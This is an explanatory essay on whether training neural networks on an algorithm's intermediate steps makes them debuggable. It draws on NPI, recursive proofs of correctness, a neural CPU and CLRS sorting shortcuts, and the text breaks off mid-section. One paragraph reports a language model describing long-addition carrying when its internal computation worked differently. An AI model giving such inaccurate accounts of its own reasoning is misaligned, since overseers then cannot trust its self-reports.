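# Can supervising a neural network's intermediate steps make it debuggable?

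## What debugging a neural network would mean

A neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that training adjusts, rather than on instructions that a programmer writes, so when it gives a wrong answer there is usually no faulty line of code to find. Intermediate supervision is one proposed remedy. Developers choose a procedure they already know, such as long addition or a sorting algorithm, and train the network to reproduce the procedure's intermediate values as well as its final answer. They hope to debug the network much as they would debug ordinary software, by comparing its steps with the known ones, finding the first step that goes wrong and repairing it.

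Researchers have tried supervising the intermediate steps of networks that run small programs, sort lists, multiply numbers, classify images and solve mazes. The hope that this will make networks debuggable rests on several assumptions, which are easier to tell apart once we know what debugging involves in ordinary software.

### Debugging ordinary software

Andreas Zeller's *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* describes a software failure as the end of a chain. A programmer writes a faulty piece of code, called a defect. When the program runs that code, the defect can put a wrong value into the program's state, which is the content of all its variables at that moment. Later steps copy and transform the wrong value until it reaches the output, where somebody notices it. A later step may instead overwrite or correct the wrong value, so a program can give right answers and still contain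 a defect. Debugging is mostly working back along the chain to the point where a correct state becomes incorrect.

*Scientific Debugging*, a chapter of Zeller's textbook *Why Programs Fail*, gives the example of a function that should sort lists but turns [2, 1, 3] into [3, 1, 2]. The function is meant to sort everything after the first item and then insert the first item in its place. A developer checks the partial results and finds that it sorts [3] correctly but turns [1, 3] into [3, 1]. The only step between those two results is the insertion of 1 into [3], so the fault must be in the insertion code. There the developer finds a line that puts a small item at the end of the list instead of the front. Correcting that line fixes the function.

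The method works because someone can say what each partial result should have been. Without a specification, Zeller writes, "there are no errors, only surprises". He also writes that this step-by-step questioning has not proved effective on real applications, in part because a large program produces millions of partial results, many of them far too big for a person to judge. An automatic oracle that checks the results against a specification removes that difficulty. A known algorithm can serve as this oracle, since running it on the same input gives the right value at every step. This is a large part of the appeal of intermediate supervision.

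Finding a wrong value does not show that it caused the failure. Another program in the same chapter receives 11 and 14 to sort, but prints 0 and 11. The developer suspects the variable that stores the length of the list, which is 3 instead of 2. To test this, the developer pauses the program, sets the variable to 2 and lets the run continue. The developer changes the code that passed in the wrong length only after seeing that the output is now correct. Zeller's rule is that a suspected cause counts as a cause only once somebody has changed it and the failure has gone away.

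### What end-to-end training leaves out

Most networks consist of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes a new list to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, which stay fixed afterwards. The activations are the numbers that the layers compute for a particular input, and they are the closest thing a network has to a program's state.

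Training usually starts from random weights. Developers give the network an input whose correct answer they know, and a formula called the loss produces a single number that measures how far the network's output is from that answer. Gradient descent then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Developers repeat these steps over many examples and save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way so that they can later examine the network as it was at each of those stages.

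In end-to-end training, the loss measures only the final answer. All weight settings that produce right answers are equally good by that measure, and the loss does not train a given activation to hold a carried digit or anything else a person could name. A developer can print every activation in the network but has no list of correct values to compare them with.

The computation a network learns can be quite different from the method taught in school. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Two paths run in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit, and their results combine to give 95. When asked how it did this, the model describes carrying the 1. A developer who compared the model's computation with long addition step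 by step would report a mismatch even though there is no error, and the model's explanation would add to the confusion.

Mistakes in the training set-up are also hard to notice. Andrej Karpathy's 2019 guide *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* explains that ordinary code often halts with an error message when something is wrong, whereas network training mostly carries on and yields a slightly worse network. In one of his examples, a developer mirrors some of the training images from left to right but forgets to mirror their labels. The network can still do fairly well, because it can learn to detect the mirrored images and flip its own predictions. Practitioners have tools for logging and plotting training runs, but *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025) reports that many of those interviewed still inspected failures by hand, some with print statements and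 home-made scripts.

AI agents have recently become able to do some of this work, and their results suggest what debugging is like when the final score is the main guide. *Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo and colleagues, 2026) had an AI agent plant two or three bugs in the weights of each of 42 trained networks. Other agents then had 25 minutes to restore each network's performance by editing weights, with no retraining. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, recovered 80% of the lost performance on average, while most models recovered between 10% and 38%. Finding the bugs was easier than repairing them, and 13 of the 19 models found them in at least two thirds of their trials. The most common failure was undoing a correct edit, and in 85% of those cases the edit had not raised the score.

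That last figure partly reflects the benchmark's design. Faro and colleagues selected bugs that mask each other, so undoing any one of them alone recovers less than 20% of the loss. Natural faults may mask each other less. Still, one trial shows how checking the intermediate steps could help. Although one repair had not changed the score, Astra kept it because the repaired layers now resembled the healthy ones. This comparison gave Astra a standard for judging the middle of the network without relying on the final score. Intermediate supervision is meant to provide such a standard from the start.

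### Training on the steps

Suppose that the target procedure, meaning the known algorithm that developers want the network to carry out, passes through intermediate values $s_1, \dots, s_K$ before it reaches the answer $y$. The full record of those values for one input is a trace. The network, with weights $\theta$, produces its own versions $\hat{s}_1, \dots, \hat{s}_K$ and $\hat{y}$. The combined loss is

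$$L(\theta) = \ell(\hat{y}, y) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k \, \ell_k(\hat{s}_k, s_k)$$

where $\ell$ measures the error in the answer, $\ell_k$ measures the error in the $k$-th intermediate value, and each $\lambda_k$ is a weight that the developers choose. Setting every $\lambda_k$ to zero gives back end-to-end training. Raising them pushes gradient descent to attend more to the steps, possibly at some cost to the answer. The general form is not special to algorithms. A survey by Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, gives much the same formula for networks that learn to produce an explanation along with each prediction.

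Developers have to choose where the network will represent $\hat{s}_k$. They might reserve a few activations for it or have the network write it as part of its output. Either way, gradient descent adjusts the weights until the right value appears in the chosen place. A probe, by contrast, is a small separate model that a researcher trains to read a value from the activations, usually without changing the network. A successful probe shows that the value can be recovered from the activations, but not that anyone trained the network to put it there or that the rest of the network uses it.

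Developers also have to decide what input each step receives during training. Under teacher forcing, each step receives the correct previous state, regardless of what the network predicted. This makes errors easy to locate, because a wrong value at step 12 cannot be caused by a wrong value at step 11. But when the network is in use, each step receives the network's own earlier output. If its errors are independent, a network that gets 99% of steps right when given correct states will complete 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time. It may do worse, because it was not trained on slightly wrong states.

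Take 47 + 38. Long addition starts with the units: 7 and 8 make 15, so write 5 and carry 1. Then the tens: 4 and 3 and the carried 1 make 8. The answer is 85, and the trace includes a units digit of 5 and a carry of 1. If every error is squared, the combined loss for this sum is

$$L = (\hat{y} - 85)^2 + \lambda_u(\hat{u} - 5)^2 + \lambda_c(\hat{c} - 1)^2$$

with $\hat{u}$ for the network's units digit and $\hat{c}$ for its carry.

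Suppose a network drops the carry. It gets the units digit right, but computes a carry of 0 and outputs 75. The answer term of the loss is 100, so a developer can tell that the answer is off by ten but not why. Another network could also output 75 by computing the carry correctly and then adding 4, 3 and 1 to get 7. The carry term is positive for the first network and zero for the second, so a developer who looks at the terms separately knows which step to work on. This is like the sorting example, except that the known algorithm, rather than a person, determines which partial results are correct.

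Now suppose a network outputs 85, with a units digit of 5 and a carry of 1, so every term of the loss is zero. It could still be computing the carry on a side branch that nothing else reads, because training rewarded it for outputting a carry. It could get the answer by another route, for instance by estimating that the sum lies somewhere from 81 to 89 and computing separately that it ends in 5. The carry would then be correct but have no effect on the answer. No choice of $\lambda_c$ would expose this, because the error it multiplies is zero.

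Researchers can test whether a network uses an intermediate step by intervening, which means changing an activation while the network is running and checking whether the output changes to match. This is like setting the list length to 2 by hand. Anthropic's researchers did this to a language model that had correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, the output changed to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model was using the intermediate step. For 47 + 38, the corresponding test is to force the carry to 0.

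| Network | Carry before the test | Answer before the test | Answer with the carry forced to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows long addition | 1 | 85 | 75 |
| Drops the carry | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Computes the carry but ignores it | 1 | 85 | 85 |

The network in the top row executes the procedure faithfully, which means it computes the answer through the procedure's own steps, and changing a step changes the answer accordingly. The network in the bottom row uses a shortcut, a different computation that happens to give right answers on the training data. The difference matters most to a developer when the shortcut fails, because the carry will still read 1 and the check will still pass, so the developer will look for the fault in the wrong place.

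### The argument, premise by premise

The case for debugging by intermediate supervision needs all of the following to be true.

1. Developers know a procedure for the task. For addition and sorting they do. For most of what people ask of large language models, nobody can write one down.
2. Each state of the procedure can have a definite place in the network. This is simplest when the network runs one step at a time, as the procedure does. A network that processes all the digits of a sum at once needs a separate place for every carry, and it has to settle them all within a fixed number of layers.
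3. Training makes the network match those states. Gradient descent may stall, or may trade accuracy on the carry for accuracy on the answer. Developers can at least see this happening, because they can measure each term of the loss at every checkpoint.
4. A match means that the network uses the states. Right answers do not establish this. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) makes the point that a model can output a sorted list without carrying out the sorting algorithm that supplied its training steps. The network with the idle carry shows that right intermediate values do not establish it either.
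5. A match on the tested inputs extends to other inputs. A network that handles carries perfectly in two-digit sums may lose them in twenty-digit ones. Ordinary software has a version of this problem too, and Zeller repeats Edsger Dijkstra's old warning that testing can reveal defects but can never prove their absence. With ordinary code, though, a developer can read the loop and see that it treats the twentieth digit like the second.
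6. Developers can repair a fault once they have located it. In code they edit a line. In a network the same weights may serve many steps at once, so more training on carries could disturb the digits, and the repaired network needs checking again from the beginning.

These claims can fail separately, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next. A low loss on the intermediate values is evidence that training produced a match, but weak evidence that the network uses those values. Interventions can test whether it uses them, but only on the inputs where someone intervenes. Testing the claim about repair requires making a repair and then running a fresh test.

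Each state needs a fixed meaning as well as a definite place. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this point in a February 2016 post, "Approval-directed algorithm learning", about training a system by judging its individual steps. He noted that a step can't be judged on its own if the rest of the network determines what the program state means. For example, one part of a network might write the carry into a memory cell and another part read it. If the two parts learn together from final answers alone, they may settle on a code in which 0 stands for "carry" and 1 for "no carry", or on something much less tidy. The code works as long as both parts share it, but nobody can tell from the writing step alone whether writing a 1 was correct, because that depends on how the reading part uses it.

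Intermediate supervision meets Christiano's condition for the part of the network that writes the carry, since the trace defines 1 as "carry" and the loss penalises anything else. The condition is harder to meet for the part that reads the carry. If that part also learns from the network's final answers, it may ignore the designated cell and use some other signal in the activations, in which case the value with the fixed meaning has no effect on the result. To fix the meaning for both parts, developers would have to train the reading step on carries with the agreed meaning and design the network so that this step can't get the same information elsewhere.

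### Algorithm-informed neural networks

Wang, Uddin and Nirjon (2026) address that demand in *Towards Algorithmically Grounded Embedded AI Models*, a short paper from the SenSys conference on embedded AI and sensing. They divide a classical algorithm into blocks and build a small neural network for each one, connected in the same order. To choose which items to pack under a weight limit, for example, a simple algorithm scores each item by its value per unit of weight, ranks the scores and takes items from the top. The network then has a scoring block, an ordering block and a selection block. One training method that Wang and colleagues describe uses a weighted sum of losses, one for each block, which is the intermediate part of the combined loss above. They say that the resulting network supports "program-like debugging", in which a developer can trace an error to a particular block.

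Wang and colleagues built two such networks. One detects falls from the readings of a wearable motion sensor. Its structure comes from a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which an unseen state changes step by step and produces the readings. The other recognises spoken keywords by aligning a recording with stored examples. Both learned from less data than the conventional networks used for comparison. The keyword network was up to 7.75% more accurate with half the training data.

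The finished fall detector was 99.21% accurate, which left too few mistakes to study, so Wang and colleagues trained a weaker version that was 84.51% accurate. They attached a small monitoring model to each of its two learned blocks and found that a straight line through the monitors' outputs separated correct runs from incorrect ones with 98.95% accuracy. For a weakened keyword network that was 64.38% accurate, the same separation was 77.38% accurate. Labeling every run correct would already score 84.51% and 64.38% on the same mix of runs, so the fall monitor's result is impressive and the keyword monitor's is much less so.

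Wang and colleagues attributed an error to the block whose monitor contributed most to the verdict. They neither planted a fault in a known block to see whether the method would identify it nor repaired a block to show that the errors went away. By Zeller's standard, they found anomalies, which are a good place to start looking for causes.

The experiments also use less intermediate supervision than the general description suggests. The keyword network had none, because all three of its blocks learned together from the final task. In the fall detector, the first block learned from final labels, and the second had extra loss terms that kept its starting and transition probabilities close to those of a hidden Markov model fitted beforehand. Those probabilities are parameters of the algorithm, not intermediate values it computes for a given recording. So the experiments provide some evidence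 about building a network structured like an algorithm, but rather little about whether training on the algorithm's steps makes a network debuggable.

### Why not just run the algorithm?

Anyone who can write down the correct carry for every sum can also write a program that adds. The program would be faster, use less compute and always be right, and a developer could debug it by reading it. Training a network to imitate the program seems to take a lot of effort and produce a worse result.

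One reason to study networks trained on known algorithms is that they provide a controlled test of debugging. For addition or sorting, researchers can compute the correct value of every step for as many inputs as they like, so they can tell whether a network follows the algorithm or takes a shortcut. Faro and colleagues similarly planted bugs so that they would know the right diagnosis in advance and could check whether a method found the real fault or merely improved the score. A failure on this kind of test is more informative than a success. If developers cannot debug a network even with a complete specification of the algorithm, they have little reason to expect success without one, whereas a success leaves open whether the method would work without the specification.

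The other reply is that the known procedure may be only one part of the job. If the numbers 47 and 38 are handwritten and photographed, the hard part is reading the digits, for which nobody has an exact algorithm. Wang and colleagues similarly answer the objection by arguing that classical algorithms work well when their assumptions hold but often do poorly on noisy sensor data, and that a network structured like the algorithm can learn to compensate while keeping that structure.

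A sharper form of the objection is that a network could read the digits and ordinary code could add them. That is often the right design, but it is awkward when the learned parts have to train through the exact part. Gradient descent requires computing how a small change in one step would alter the final loss, and ordinary code with yes-or-no branches does not provide that. *Compiling to linear neurons* (Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with Cajal, a small programming language whose programs translate into network layers, and proves that the translation is correct. In its example task, a network takes the image of a handwritten digit, returns it unchanged if it is a 1, and otherwise transforms it into a 1. The researchers write the "if" as code and compile it into the network. Training supplies the test for whether an image is a 1 and the transformation, which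 nobody knows how to write. The paper reports that networks built this way learn faster and from less data, and are easier to debug.

Here the known step needs no supervision because it is correct by construction. So far the method covers only programs that work on true-or-false values, and the learned parts around the known step still need checking. For example, the test could return "not a 1" for every image while the transformation learned to leave every 1 unchanged. The network's outputs would all be right, but the compiled "if" would take the same branch every time. A developer who had also trained the test on labelled images, so that it had to return "yes" for a 1, would see the problem at once.

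## Programs learned from execution traces

Supervising intermediate steps is most likely to make a network debuggable when its intermediate states are program states, written outside the network where a developer can read them. Researchers built several such networks in the 2010s. For a few of them, researchers could prove, by checking a finite number of steps, that the network would give the right answer on inputs of any length.

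### A network that calls subprograms

Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, taught a network to add long numbers and sort lists by calling smaller programs, much as ordinary code calls functions. Their system, NPI, stores its intermediate results on a scratch pad, a grid of cells outside the network. For addition, the grid has four rows, for the two numbers, the carries and the answer. Each row has a movable pointer, and the network reads only the four cells under the pointers.

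A recurrent network known as the core makes the decisions. It runs one step at a time and passes a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. A separate program memory holds a learned code for each program, such as ADD or CARRY. The same core runs every program, and the code it receives determines which one it is running. Each step goes as follows:

1. The core receives the current program's code, any arguments that the calling program passed along, and the contents of the cells under the pointers.
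2. It outputs the next program to call, the arguments for that program, and the probability that the current program has finished.
3. If it calls a program, ordinary code saves the caller's hidden state on a stack and starts the new program with a hidden state of zeros.
4. Once the probability of having finished passes 0.5, the program ends and the caller carries on from its saved hidden state.

A program named ACT performs the operations on the scratch pad. It calls no other programs, and its arguments specify which pointer to move or which digit to write.

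In one trace, a trained network adds 96 and 125. ADD starts with the pointers on the units column, where the digits are 6 and 5, and calls ADD1, the program for a single column. ADD1 writes a 1 in the answer row, because 6 and 5 make 11, and then calls CARRY. CARRY moves the carry pointer one column left, writes a 1 and moves the pointer back. ADD then calls LSHIFT, which moves all four pointers one column left. The next call to ADD1 reads a 9, a 2 and the carried 1, so it writes a 2 and carries again. The last column also gives a 2, so the answer is 221.

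NPI trains on full traces, which give the correct output for every one of these steps. At step $t$, training raises

$$\log P(i_{t+1} \mid h_t) + \log P(a_{t+1} \mid h_t) + \log P(r_t \mid h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state, $i_{t+1}$ is the correct next program, $a_{t+1}$ is its correct arguments, and $r_t$ records whether the current program should stop. There is no separate term for the final answer, because the right steps always leave the right digits on the scratch pad. Training uses teacher forcing, with both the program and the scratch pad taken from the trace.

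Unlike in the 47 + 38 example, the carry can't go unused in this design. ADD1 starts each column with an empty hidden state and no arguments, so the carry row is its only source of information about the previous column. If the network gets the sums right, it must be reading the carry. The design therefore meets the condition that followed from Christiano's argument.

Reed and de Freitas also used the step errors to guide training. Every 1,000 training steps, they measured the network's error on each program, then drew more examples of the programs with the highest error. This worked much better than the best schedule they had designed by hand.

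After training on sums of up to 20 digits, NPI added correctly at every length tested, up to 3,000 digits. When trained on bubble sort traces for lists of up to 20 items, it could sort much longer lists but began to fail at around 60 items. The trace showed that the pointers were taking the wrong number of steps as they swept across the list. Reed and de Freitas suspected a problem with counting but did not repair it.

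### Proving a learned program correct

Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, found a fix that changed NPI's training traces but not its architecture. In the original bubble sort, a single call sweeps the whole list, so the core's hidden state builds up over as many steps as the list is long. Training on short lists does not determine how that state will behave after 60 steps. Cai and colleagues rewrote the traces to use recursion, so that the program handles one position and then calls itself to handle the rest. Every call starts with a hidden state of zeros, which carries no information about the positions already handled.

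They trained recursive and non-recursive networks on the same problems, then tested them on 30 random inputs of each size.

| Task and training data | Input size | Correct without recursion | Correct with recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort, 100 traces of up to 2 items | 3 | 6.7% | 100% |
| | 8 | 0% | 100% |
| | 90 | 0% | 100% |
| Quicksort, 4 traces of 5 items | 7 | 100% | 100% |
| | 20 | 30% | 100% |
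| | 70 | 0% | 100% |
| Topological sort, 1 trace of 5 nodes | 5 | 6.7% | 100% |
| | 70 | 0% | 100% |

(Topological sort puts the nodes of a graph in an order that respects its one-way links, like a list of tasks in which some must come before others.)

Bubble sort has three loops, so Cai and colleagues could test the cause more closely. When they made only the outermost loop recursive, the network sorted 23% of three-item lists and none of the eight-item lists. When they made all three recursive, it sorted every list. These results meet Zeller's standard for a diagnosis. But the repair required training a new network on new traces, so it offers little evidence about how to repair one that is already trained.

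For addition, testing alone could not separate the two versions. With 200 training traces, both were correct on every length tried, up to 5,000 digits. But only the recursive version came with a proof. Its central statement is

$$\forall i \in V, \quad M(i) \Downarrow P(i)$$

Here $P$ is the correct program, $M$ is the network, and $V$ is the set of all input sequences that the core can receive within one call when $P$ runs on a valid problem. The statement means that $M$ produces the same step as $P$ on every sequence in $V$.

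To see why this is enough, suppose the network makes a mistake in a million-digit sum, and consider its first wrong step. Every earlier step was correct, so the scratch pad is in a state that the correct program would also have reached. The core's hidden state depends only on the inputs it has received since the current call began, and that sequence of inputs belongs to $V$. But the network passed the check on every sequence in $V$, so the step can't be wrong.

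The check is practical because $V$ is finite and often small. Each recursive call to ADD handles one column, moves to the next and makes a new call. Two neighbouring columns contain four digits and an incoming carry, giving at most 20,000 combinations, plus some cases at the ends of the numbers. Cai and colleagues covered them all with 20,181 sums. Topological sort needed 73 graphs. Quicksort and a modified bubble sort needed only one ten-item list each, because running the algorithm on that list produces every situation in $V$. The trained recursive networks reproduced the correct trace on all of these problems.

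The proof makes four assumptions. The scratch pad, pointers and call stack have to work exactly as specified, which is reasonable because they are ordinary code. The program the network is checked against has to be correct, since a network that matches a faulty program will make the same errors. The inputs have to be valid, which for the 20,181 sums meant two numbers of equal length with no leading zeros, although Cai and colleagues say that both restrictions can be removed. Most importantly, $V$ must be complete. Cai and colleagues built $V$ by starting with every observation the core could receive at the beginning of a run, working out which observations could come next under the correct program, and repeating. They did much of this reasoning by hand, and a missed case would make the proof incomplete.

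Exhaustive checking was possible because the states were discrete, each had a fixed meaning, and only a few could occur in each call. Discrete states make the cases countable, and researchers have since added such states to networks that sort. Because the meanings are fixed, the correct program can supply the right step for each case. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) argues that a finite set of traces normally leaves open how a learned procedure continues beyond them, but here each call has so few possible cases that the set covers them all. *Improving the Universality and Learnability of Neural Programmer-Interpreters with Combinator Abstraction* (Xiao, Liao and Yuan, 2018) simplified the task further by introducing four general patterns for combining programs, which reduced the number and complexity of programs that the core had to interpret.

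Keeping the number of cases small also means giving the network less to do. In the original bubble sort, the core received the two numbers under the pointers and had to compare them. This made $V$ so large that Cai and colleagues changed the input to indicate which number was larger. They also simplified quicksort because an earlier version, which had worked just as well in tests, was too complicated to analyse. The network then has to learn only a small table of which step follows which situation.

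The method is hardest to apply where a network would be most useful, such as when the digits are photographs of handwriting. The core can then receive an unlimited number of different inputs in a single column, and Cai and colleagues say their procedure is inadequate for such tasks.

### How much of the trace a network needs

NPI needs full traces because its choice of which program to call is discrete. Gradients can't pass through that choice, just as they can't pass through a branch in ordinary code, so the training data must supply the correct choice at every step. Full traces are hard to produce for any procedure that developers can demonstrate only in part.

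*Training Neural Machines with Trace-Based Supervision* (Mirman, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2018) studied networks without this restriction. One was the neural Turing machine, which reads and writes an external memory by spreading its attention over many cells at once. Because that attention varies smoothly, the network can learn from answers alone, and developers can add whatever part of the trace they have. Another was the neural random-access machine, originally trained only on inputs and outputs in *Neural Random-Access Machines* (2015).

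In one example, a neural Turing machine had to copy a string of bits and flip the third. Trained without traces, one network overfitted its training data and moved around its memory chaotically. Another generalised to longer strings, but it read the third bit more weakly than the others for no clear reason and made erratic reads and writes near the end. When Mirman and colleagues supplied the correct reading positions for just 10% of the training examples, every run produced a network that generalised and read the string in order. A small part of the trace was therefore enough to select a readable solution from several that fitted the answers. Across their experiments, adding trace supervision generally improved training and generalisation compared with using answers alone, even when the traces were noisy.

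The bit-flipping task is very simple, and how much of the trace a network needs also depends on its architecture. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) trained networks to track the order of a set of items through a Python session that reordered them and sometimes printed the current state. Linear recurrent networks, whose hidden state changes by a linear rule at each step, generalised reliably when the code rarely printed the state. Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, failed even when the code printed it often.

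Another option is to check whole subprograms without supervising their individual steps. *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning* (2019) replaced NPI's traces with a specification of each program and a test of whether it had finished successfully. Developers can write such a test without knowing the best sequence of steps, but from its result they learn only which subprogram failed, not where inside it the first mistake occurred.

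### A neural processor with a readable record

In July 2026, Silva trained a network that is closer to a computer's processor than earlier networks in this line of work (*A Symbolic Neural CPU for Quantization-Simulated Writeback and Interpretable Program Execution*). It runs programs made of simple instructions. The program's state is a set of registers, each holding a list of numbers between 0 and 1. An instruction names one of eight operations, such as "add" or "shift left", along with two registers to read and one to write. The network selects an operation, fixed code computes the result, and only the destination register changes.

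For every instruction, a reader can inspect the operation the network selected, the probabilities it gave to the alternatives, the registers involved and the contents of all registers afterwards. In versions with an external memory, a reader can also see which cells the network read and wrote. An ordinary interpreter runs the same program to provide the correct operation and register values. The training loss has separate terms for the operation, the registers after each step and the final registers.

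Trained on programs of 10 to 60 instructions, the main network reproduced the interpreter's register values exactly on programs of 1,000 instructions. But the part that selects the operation receives the operation's name as an input, and the arithmetic is not learned. Silva explains that the match therefore shows only that the network carries out the instruction it is given, and doesn't show whether it can work out which operation is needed.

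Some of the mismatches in the record were not faults. One version of the network rounds every result to eight bits, as cheap hardware might. On programs of 200 instructions, only 56% of its runs ended with every register value within 0.01 of the interpreter's, even though it chose the right operation at every step. When Silva made the interpreter round the same way, the differences disappeared on five test sets. The unrounded network chose an operation other than the expected one in about 4% of steps near the 1,000-instruction limit, yet every register was still correct. Silva suggests that it was choosing operations with the same effect, and two of the eight, AND and multiply, are the same function in this system. A step-by-step check therefore needs a reference that does the same arithmetic as the network and accepts equivalent steps.

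Silva also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without the loss term for the operation, the network chose the correct operation only 74.5% of the time on 200-instruction programs, and its average error in the final registers rose from zero to 0.041. The other loss terms rewarded correct registers, but the network could approximate these by blending several operations, which made the record much less useful. A transformer that predicted the registers directly did worse still, with an average error of 0.059, and had no operations to inspect. Removing the external memory made no difference. The memory was idle on these programs, so inspecting it would not have helped a developer explain the network's behaviour.

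The experiments include something close to a full debugging cycle. A network with wider registers, trained on programs of at most 40 instructions, ran perfectly for several hundred steps and then began to drift. In the record, the errors always began near step 494, whether the program had 500 instructions or 1,000. Silva retrained the network several times, changing one setting at a time. Training on programs of up to 80 instructions removed the failure, while training for three times as long on short programs made it worse. Silva concludes that the short training programs caused the failure. That is plausible, but halving the number of memory cells also removed it, and each variant was trained only once, so chance may have contributed to these results.

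Cai and colleagues' proof rules out this kind of late failure. Silva's network can't have the same guarantee, because its hidden state carries over from one instruction to the next through the whole program and influences the choice of operation, so a network can be correct for 400 steps and fail at the 494th. If that choice depended only on the instruction's label, eight checks would be enough to verify it.

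Another repair gave the network more of the answer. Silva trained a separate controller on RISC-V, a standard instruction set for real processors, and the step-by-step comparison showed that it was weak on some kinds of instruction, such as jumps to an address held in a register. Silva then supplied facts computed by ordinary code, such as whether a branch condition was true or a memory address was valid. Accuracy on the weak instructions rose to 100%, and the share of new programs with every decision correct rose from 30.4% to 92.2%. On programs longer than those in training, that share rose from 1.8% to 69.2%. It was still well below 100% because one mistake is enough to spoil a run, even though the controller then made 99.2% of individual decisions correctly on those longer programs.

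The hardest tests hid the operation's name, so the network had to infer it from the registers. The tasks also required the network to store values and use them much later, for example to reverse a long sequence. On unfamiliar tasks and lengths, the main network's average register error was 0.343, with registers ranging from 0 to 1. Removing the memory raised the error only to 0.364, so the memory was helping little. A redesigned memory that feeds stored values directly into the arithmetic reduced the error to 0.301, or 0.243 with eight-bit rounding. The redesign helped most on tasks like pushing items onto a stack and taking them off again. Long reversals remained difficult because the network has to infer the operation, keep many values in order and write each one back at the right time. The record shows where such a run departs from the correct one, but Silva has not yet found a change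 to the network that fixes the problem.

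## Sorting and graph search: right answers by other steps

NPI had to read each carry from the scratch pad because its design gave it no other source. In most later research, networks that imitate algorithms are less constrained. They pass their intermediate results from one step to the next as activations, and they are trained so that a small decoder can read the algorithm's current state from those activations. Such a network can reach the right answer by steps very different from the algorithm's, and researchers have found this in both sorting and graph search.

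### The CLRS benchmark

*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) covers 30 algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*, known as CLRS after its authors' initials. For each algorithm, it supplies random inputs, the correct outputs and the algorithm's intermediate states, called hints. All correct sorting algorithms turn the same list into the same sorted list, so only the hints distinguish one algorithm from another. Veličković and colleagues described hints as fundamental to progress, partly because a small set of inputs and outputs may not determine which algorithm produced them.

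Insertion sort, one of the 30, keeps the front of the list in order. An outer loop moves through the list, and for each item an inner loop moves that item left until it is in place. In the list (2, 4, 6, 3, 7), for example, the first three items are in order and the outer loop has reached the 3. Below, $j$ is the position the outer loop has reached, $k$ is the item's current position as it moves left, and $i$ is the position just to the left of $k$.

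| List before the comparison | $i$ | $k$ | $j$ | Comparison | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 3, 7 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 is more than 3 | Swap them |
| 2, 4, 3, 6, 7 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 is more than 3 | Swap them |
| 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 is less than 3 | End the inner loop |

The outer loop then moves on to the 7, with $j$ and $k$ at position 5 and $i$ at position 4.

The benchmark represents every task as a graph, a set of nodes connected by edges. For sorting, each item is a node. The items stay where they are, and each has a pointer to the item before it in the current order. The first item points to itself. Inserting the 3 changes three pointers: the 3 now points to the 2 instead of the 6, the 4 to the 3 instead of the 2, and the 7 to the 6 instead of the 3. Veličković and colleagues record this as a single step rather than three comparisons, because a network that receives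 the whole list as input can find the right place at once. A list of 16 items therefore takes 15 steps.

The standard network for the benchmark has encoders, a processor and decoders. Each step goes as follows:

1. The encoders turn each item's value, its original position and the current hints into a list of numbers for its node.
2. The processor, a graph neural network, sends a message from every node to every other node. Each node combines the messages it receives and updates its numbers.
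3. The decoders read the next hints from the updated numbers, including each node's pointer and the current positions of $i$ and $j$.
4. The predicted hints and the updated numbers both go into the next step. After the last step, another decoder reads the final answer.

In a common version of the processor, node $v$ has numbers $h_v$ and updates them by

$$m_v = \max_u f_m(h_u, h_v), \qquad h_v' = f_r(h_v, m_v)$$

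where $f_m$ and $f_r$ are small learned networks and the maximum applies to each number in the message separately. The same processor runs at every step and works on lists of any length. Its loss is the combined loss from before, with the hints as the intermediate values. In the original experiments, each training step received the correct hints half of the time and the network's own predictions otherwise.

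The fourth step in the list lets the network bypass the hints. The next step receives the hints along with all the other numbers at each node, and training does not give those other numbers any fixed meaning. The network can use them to carry out a different computation and only report the hints along the way. Veličković and colleagues noted in a footnote that networks trained on hints usually do not match them perfectly and deviate from the algorithm in subtle ways.

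The networks were trained on inputs of 16 nodes and tested on inputs of 64. The network that did best at the training size scored above 90% on nearly all the tasks at that size, but it placed only 11.83% of the sorting pointers correctly on longer lists. A different network had the best average score at the larger size, 50.84% across the benchmark's eight types of algorithm.

### Lists sorted ahead of schedule

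In September 2026, Konstantinos Mylonas and Thrasyvoulos Spyropoulos tested whether one of these networks was performing insertion sort. For *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, they trained the official CLRS network on the task and recorded the losses for the final answer and the hints separately. Over 1,000 training steps, the answer loss fell quickly and stayed fairly low, while the hint loss remained high, fluctuating with only a slight downward trend. The network's accuracy on a representative hint was low at all 15 steps of the run.

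A developer who plotted only the total loss would have seen training make progress, but the separate curves showed that almost all of the progress was on the answer. Intermediate supervision was useful here because it made the mismatch detectable without any special tools. The result also contradicts the assumption that training a network on the steps makes it match them.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos then tested when the answer became available inside the network. After each step, they fed the nodes' numbers to the decoder that normally reads the answer after the last step. They counted a fully sorted list as an early solution if it appeared before the reference algorithm had finished. Of 64 test lists of 16 items each, 5 gave an early solution at step 2, 13 at step 3, 32 at step 4 and 52 by step 10.

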